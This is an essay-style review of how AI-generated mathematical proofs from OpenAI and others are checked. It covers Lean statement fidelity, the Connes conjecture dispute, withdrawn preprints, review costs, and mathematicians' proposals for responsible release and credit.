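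The "restricted range" example shows what a reviewer may have to work out. Property (T) is a rigidity condition on a group. It concerns all the ways the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and possibly infinitely many dimensions. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this restriction matters.

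OpenAI's groups are countable, so the restriction should be harmless for them. If the condition fails, some vector is a counterexample, and a countable group moves that vector to at most countably many places. Those places span a Hilbert space small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe, so the restricted definition covers this case too. An expert could settle the question quickly but would first have to notice it.

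The six kinds overlap, and other lists divide them differently. *Lean Atlas* lists missing or extra assumptions as a separate kind. It also cites a 2022 analysis of 150 failed automatic translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common failure. Translation systems have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI's files suggest that checking definitions is still most of the reviewer's work.

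### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture is that, for any ICC group with property (T), the group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from the group, determines the group. A group is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes", if it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are elements of the form hgh⁻¹.

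Small finite groups show how an algebra can fail to determine its group. The two groups with four elements are addition on a four-hour clock and addition of pairs of bits without carrying. They have the same algebra, four separate copies of the complex numbers, but only the clock has an element that takes four steps to return to zero. These groups are finite, so they don't contradict the conjecture. OpenAI's counterexample uses a similar difference inside much larger groups.

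Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute that followed OpenAI's announcement. Within a day, a critique claimed that the constructed groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique's own group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of a qualified specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it means.

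They use this case to illustrate their "doubtful condition" and argue that a reviewer can't settle such a doubt by reading the statement alone. That seems wrong here. By their own account, the formal theorem includes the ICC condition, defined in the standard way. The kernel has accepted a proof that the groups satisfy it. The kernel would have rejected a proof that applied a lemma to the wrong kind of group, so the critique's objection could still apply to the written proof, but not to the formal theorem. A specialist would only have had to check the other definitions, such as those of property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra.

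Later evidence supports OpenAI's result. Sienicki and Sienicki report one assessment of this chapter, which found the main construction sound. Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) gives a separate counterexample, found mainly by AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine a commutative group with a second group that acts on it. OpenAI changes the commutative group, while Zhou keeps both groups and changes the action. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC. There may be a third counterexample. Levent Alpöge reported, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that Claude Fable had solved the problem within a day of the announcement, without internet access.

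Zhou's pair of groups is enough to refute the conjecture, but it does not replace OpenAI's infinite family. As Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, the mathematician Sorin Popa had asked whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. OpenAI's family shows that the answer is no, whereas Zhou's pair leaves the question open. Anyone who cites OpenAI's answer to Popa still depends on those 223 lines matching the original claim.

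### Papers whose code omits the main theorem

Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. Buzzard looked at the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem of every paper, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. A reader who sees only that the paper comes with Lean code could still conclude that software has checked the proof of Lech's conjecture.

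The 13 per cent probably understates how often the papers and the code differ, because it counts only results whose main theorem is missing. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the release's written and formal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways", but gives no number.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest distinguishing between the theorem in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement claimed in the announcement. For Lech's conjecture, the theorem in the Lean code differs from the one in the paper.

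### Making a statement easier to check

The most direct remedy is to use definitions that other people have already checked. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the statement files longer. Avigad and colleagues want a much larger, high-quality shared library, and they worry that a rush to formalize everything will produce code that nobody uses. In a library that many people use, a wrong definition is likely to break somebody's theorem, which gives that person a reason to fix it.

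If a project has already written its own definition, someone can prove in Lean that it is equivalent to the library's. For example, they could prove that a group is ICC under the local definition exactly when it is ICC under Mathlib's. Reviewers can then skip the local definition, because Lean's kernel has checked the equivalence. This method doesn't work for theorems that are already proved. Any two true statements imply each other, so proving them equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

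Tests on known cases can also expose a bad definition. A definition of ICC should exclude the integers under addition, where each element is conjugate only to itself, and include the free group on two generators, where every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. An AI system can write such tests, and the kernel can check them. Another useful check is to prove that at least one object satisfies all the conditions of a theorem, since otherwise the theorem is only vacuously true.

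The same kind of test works on whole statements. For a finite packing, the weaker Kepler statement has a one-line proof that takes c to be the number of balls. A very short proof of a supposedly hard claim is a warning that the formal statement is too weak to express it.

A completed proof is some evidence that the formal statement matches the original claim, because it rules out mistakes that would make the statement false. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. If the formal theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, a wrong definition that left a real group off the list would make the theorem false, and nobody could have proved it. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the statement too easy to prove. If a definition were too broad, the list would cover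 more than it should, and the theorem would be true but weaker than the original claim.

Lean Atlas helps people find the definitions they need to read. Starting from a theorem, it keeps every definition that appears in the statement, everything those definitions use, and any axioms. It drops whatever appears only in proofs, because a proof can't change what its theorem means. If everything that remains is correct and Mathlib is too, the statement has its intended meaning.

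*Lean Atlas* reports results for six projects. The tool cut the number of items to review from 227 to 14 for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, and from 1,963 to 5 for a classical theorem of Carleson on Fourier series. The reduction is much smaller for projects that consist mostly of definitions, and averaged only 27 per cent for one on digital signatures. These figures don't measure review time, and one difficult definition may take longer to judge than ten simple ones. The tool would probably help little with OpenAI's August files, because they already leave out the proofs.

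### Could a machine make this judgment?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that nobody can automate the judgment that a formal statement matches an informal question, even in principle. Software can compare only formal objects, so to prove that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, it would need a formal version of Q, S′. Someone would then have to check that S′ matches Q, which is the original problem. Adding more formal versions doesn't help, because somebody must still judge, without a proof, that one of them has the intended meaning. Their argument builds on the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 argument that no formal proof can establish how a physical computer will behave.

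The argument shows that no proof can establish statement fidelity, but not that the final judge must be human. A mathematician who compares S with Q also makes an unproved judgment, based on long experience of how other mathematicians use the words. An AI model that reads both English and Lean can make an unproved judgment too, and people can measure how often it is right.

Kallel and El Louadi object that any test of such a model depends on earlier human judgments, which cannot certify a new case. The same limit applies to human reviewers, whose records also consist of old cases. There are better, practical reasons to keep a person involved. A model that misread the problem when writing the statement may repeat the error when checking it. If a question is ambiguous, the people who asked it may be the only ones who know what they meant.

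Reviewers could test how well a model spots mismatches by planting some. They could take trusted statements from Mathlib and swap two quantifiers, drop a condition or allow a variable to be zero. Lean can often confirm that an altered statement is false or covers different cases from the original, so the test needs few expert labels. Checking the unaltered statements too would show how often the model raises a false alarm.

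AI can already reduce the human work without making the final decision. For example, a model can translate the Lean code back into English without seeing the paper, so that a mathematician who doesn't read Lean can compare the translation with the original claim. But the translation may accidentally correct a mistake in the code. If the code names a statement `FermatsLastTheorem`, the model may repeat the familiar theorem and miss the problem with zero. Replacing the names with neutral ones before the translation makes this less likely.

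A model can also look for an object that fits the formal definition but not the usual one, or the reverse. If it finds one, a person can often confirm the mismatch quickly. For example, a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 refute a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. Finding nothing is only weak evidence of a match, because the model may not have looked in the right place.

At present, often nobody is responsible for this check. Kallel and El Louadi suggest making it a named role with credit and, where possible, pay. They want journals that accept formalized results to record who did it. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, only the kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are in separate files that others can review. At the third, a named expert has read the statement, and at the highest, someone has also argued in print that it matches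 the original claim. They place OpenAI's August results at the second level.

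## What happens when proofs arrive faster than people can understand them?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly 9 per cent of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 6 per cent of those tried) and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, which is hard to compare with these results because each rate depends on how difficult the chosen problems were.

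The results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

In its announcement, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" without giving a number. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent four days after the release. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and Kevin Buzzard later found that some of the Lean code omits its paper's main theorem. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes this warning and marks which results have Lean code.

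### One sign error, three withdrawn papers

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three a day after their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts in the first few days.

Those 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure is a poor estimate of the share that contain errors, because people had read so few of the papers. Nie and colleagues later checked 11 of the OpenAI preprints with OSVERIFY, which found repairable mistakes in all of them.

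A paper that relies on other papers is riskier than it looks on its own. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page paper on it uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73 per cent. A referee who finds no mistake in the 62 pages still hasn't checked the two results they depend on.

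Reading each of the 722 manuscripts once would take about 3,600 hours at First Proof's pace of about five hours for up to 12 pages, even if all were that short. Many are much longer. The paper on the Riemann zeta function has 199 pages, which would take about 83 hours to read at the same pace.

### Why people understood some AI proofs quickly

A few AI proofs have become readable almost immediately. The Erdős unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved it in May 2026, and on the same day nine mathematicians published a version of the proof that people could follow.

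The proof was short and used theory that experts already knew, which helped. According to Epoch AI, it takes 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. Experts who know that theorem need only the citation, so the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard the idea is for a person to understand.

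On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, takes exponential time. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The machine check probably helped them, since it is easier to look for a simpler proof when you already know the theorem is true. Many computer scientists also know 3-SAT well and had results that relied on the hypothesis.

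Most AI proofs don't get this much attention. The release of 6 October gave theoretical computer scientists 73 papers at once, on 40 groups of results. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao describes sites such as the Erdős problems database, which already hold dozens of AI-written proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

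Poor writing adds to reviewers' work. According to Tao, AI-written texts often fail to relate a result to earlier research or to give an overview that lets readers decide whether the argument is worth reading. He expects this to improve.

AI proofs may be hard to understand partly because of how their arguments are structured, which better prose would not fix. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-generated and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which results each proof relies on. AI proofs from separate runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs. This difference was more likely for complex propositions and persisted when the researchers changed the prompts. However, elementary geometry is very different from current research, and a different structure is not necessarily harder to follow.

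### Does anyone have to understand a proof?

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that answers are only useful along the way. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) borrows a programming term for shortcuts that save time now but leave someone else more work later. AI models often produce what Cohn calls "math slop", messy and poorly motivated arguments that may be correct and may even contain important new ideas. Someone else then has to do the long, unpleasant work of going through them, and gets less credit than the discoverer.

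Cohn also describes an informal bargain behind lists of open problems. A mathematician who publishes a good problem gives others a useful direction to work in. In return, whoever solves it is expected to help the field absorb the solution and, if they can, to pose new problems. For example, when Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, he was glad because her solution opened up work for others. A company that takes problems from such lists and publishes proofs nobody can read breaks the bargain, even if every proof is right.

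Other writers make human understanding a condition for accepting a proof. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. They thought long machine verifications would never earn this trust, because nobody would want to read them. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede also hold that a proof must be open to human understanding. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) is an essay about a "blowup" construction, in which the solution of an equation becomes infinite in a finite time. It argues that mathematicians should not accept the construction until someone has explained the argument.

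Several people in the same essay disagree. Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers think only the order has changed, and that understanding will now come some weeks after the proof instead of before it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind welcomes useful truths even if we can't understand why they hold. Levent Doğan of Munich asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them.

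Doğan's question is fair, and better explanations would remove much of the work that Cohn complains about. But Cohn also argues that nobody can understand mathematics deeply just by being told it, so some of that work would remain. Readers have to question an argument and rebuild it themselves, which takes time however good the explanation is. The hope that people will understand a proof within weeks seems reasonable for a famous theorem, but when hundreds of papers appear in one day, most may never be read.

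### Whether it is true, how it works, and whether it was worth asking

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, "accept", for several decisions.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and somebody competent confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, we can know the theorem is true without anyone understanding the proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read such proofs, but people don't need to. They do still need to read and discuss the definitions, so the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described now matters most for the statement. Their argument still holds almost entirely where there is no formal proof.

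The zeta function paper shows how people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. It proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition, so a number theorist who reads Lean can check the statement quickly. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem, and Leech and colleagues link to a follow-up from outside the release. Authors who use the result this way need to know only its statement.

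About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and the 7/8 theorem became a special case of it. Spending 83 hours confirming that the theorem was true would have had little lasting value, though spending that time learning the method might still have been useful. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after others have been removed. The sieve may work on other problems, but only if a person or an AI system understands it well enough to adapt it.

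Cohn gives Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture as an example of a proof that the mathematical community has not been able to understand fully. Even if it is valid, it has had little of the influence one would hope for. A Lean proof would show that the conjecture is true, but it would not by itself give anyone a new method.

A field can also suffer when correct theorems arrive too quickly. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalls proving a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston thought his papers had given readers answers when they wanted understanding, and he later put much more effort into explaining ideas. This is one person's recollection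 of the effect of one mathematician's correct proofs, but AI systems can now have the same effect on many fields at once.

In a Lean community (2025) chat archive, one participant says that people who work out a proof themselves produce extra insight along the way, while a machine-generated proof can pass every test and lack this "penumbra". If so, a good write-up of the finished proof recovers only part of what people would have learned by working it out themselves.

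People also need understanding to notice when they have asked the wrong question. One paper in the October release says that multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n^(9/4) steps, compared with n³ for the usual method. An engineer who wants faster software might have asked for exactly this. But suppose the new method really takes 10¹² × n^(9/4) steps. It then beats the usual method only when n is greater than 10¹⁶, and no computer could store a matrix that large. The theorem would be true and the formal statement faithful, yet useless to the engineer. Somebody who understood the construction would see the problem at once and might know of a slower-growing constant to aim for instead. (The figure 10¹² is invented, but very large constants are common in this area.)

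It seems sensible to accept a theorem once the kernel has checked the proof and a competent reader has checked the formal statement, but to withhold full credit until somebody has explained the proof. Asking people to disbelieve a machine-checked theorem until then would deprive them of a true result, and the only benefit would be some pressure on the company.

### What mathematicians asked of OpenAI

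Before the October release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine members and support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality.

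AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, the group wants that person to follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. It makes separate requests about results that nobody yet understands. OpenAI published its papers a week later and said it had drawn on this advice.

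| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Citations to related work and readable proofs | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository |
| The model's name, prompts, reasoning summaries, time and cost | Did not name the model; gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
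| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for about 42 per cent |
| The number of failures and how the problems were chosen | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by independent non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Reporting the number of failed attempts is the clearest improvement since August, when OpenAI published ten solutions without saying how many attempts it had made. Outsiders can now see that most attempts failed, but not how many of the published proofs are valid. Finding that out would take an expert audit of a random sample.

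OpenAI also keeps a public record of revisions, and it announced the three withdrawals there within a day, much faster than a journal usually would. It would be better if somebody else kept the record, because readers now depend on the company to report its own mistakes.

AGMAI's requests for the initial release cover computing time but not the hours people spent reading. Those hours would be useful to know, because two specialists' report of no error in a 199-page paper means much more if they spent 160 hours on it than if they spent 6. Hours alone can mislead, since a slow reader is not necessarily a careful one. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest telling readers which arguments the reviewers reconstructed, which results they took from the literature and which questions remain open. A reviewer could write a short note with this information and the hours spent in a few minutes. The practice does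 not seem to be common yet.

### Levels, names and places to publish reviews

Kallel and El Louadi's four levels of assurance run from a proof that only the kernel has checked to one whose statement a named expert has defended in print. The scale is useful for formal proofs, but more than half of the October results had no complete formal proof. An informal proof would have no place on the scale, whether three specialists had read it carefully or nobody had read it at all.

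Fortnow's catalogue uses a simpler system, a "Lean" badge for each group of results with formal code. Readers can see the badge at a glance, but they can't tell from it whether the code proves the main theorem. A more informative catalogue would record separately whether the kernel accepted the proof, who read the statement, who read the written argument, and which unreviewed papers the result depends on. A result should also be rated no higher than the lowest-rated result it depends on. Under that rule, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem could not count as reviewed until somebody had reviewed the two papers it relies on.

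*From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) proposes another kind of scale, for how authors used AI. It runs from L0, for work without generative AI, to L4, where authors must list the generated sections, the formal dependencies, the audit record and the person responsible. Nobody has tested it yet. Statements about AI use help a referee decide where to look for mistakes, but someone has to check that authors provide them. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie describes doing this by hand, opening every new paper in two fields for five days in September and writing to some authors about their duty to report their methods.

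Naming the person who checked a formal statement takes little effort and gives readers someone to ask. The closest trial so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified collectively. For an ordinary result, a single name would be more practical. A mathematician may hesitate to accept this responsibility for someone else's theorem, particularly if they would be blamed for mistakes and get no credit for finding them.

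Thirty-two mathematicians discussed questions like this at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large groups of authors could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do, and include validation as a role. If the roles are not clearly separate, it recommends that the authors collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean or an AI checker has accepted them.

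Paid refereeing has worked on a small scale in First Proof, where 30 specialists graded about 40 solutions in two days. Reviewing the roughly 216 October results that lack a complete Lean proof would take more than five such meetings, even if every paper were as short as a First Proof solution. At 12 expert hours per result and, say, $150 an hour, review would cost $1,800 per result, probably more than the computing did. An AI company can afford this, but finding enough willing specialists is harder, and readers may doubt their independence if the company chooses them. AGMAI's idea of giving the money to existing non-profits would deal with the doubts about independence.

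Public review sites are easy to set up, but they don't always attract reviewers. First Proof's message board and the audit of OpenAI's ten August results both drew some reviewers, but the Erdős problems database has had much more trouble finding people to check its AI submissions. A site also needs moderators, because AI can write plausible objections as easily as plausible proofs. The critique of OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture may have been such an objection.

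More people might review and explain proofs if universities rewarded them for it. Tao wants to give more credit for exposition and refereeing, and the Harvard report recommends that hiring and promotion committees count the work of turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also suggests that authors who use a result should cite the account that will help their readers most, not automatically the first proof. A mathematician who spent a month making a 199-page AI paper readable could then receive the citations that would otherwise go to OpenAI. Departments can begin to count such work in their next round of hiring, but citation habits will probably take longer to change.
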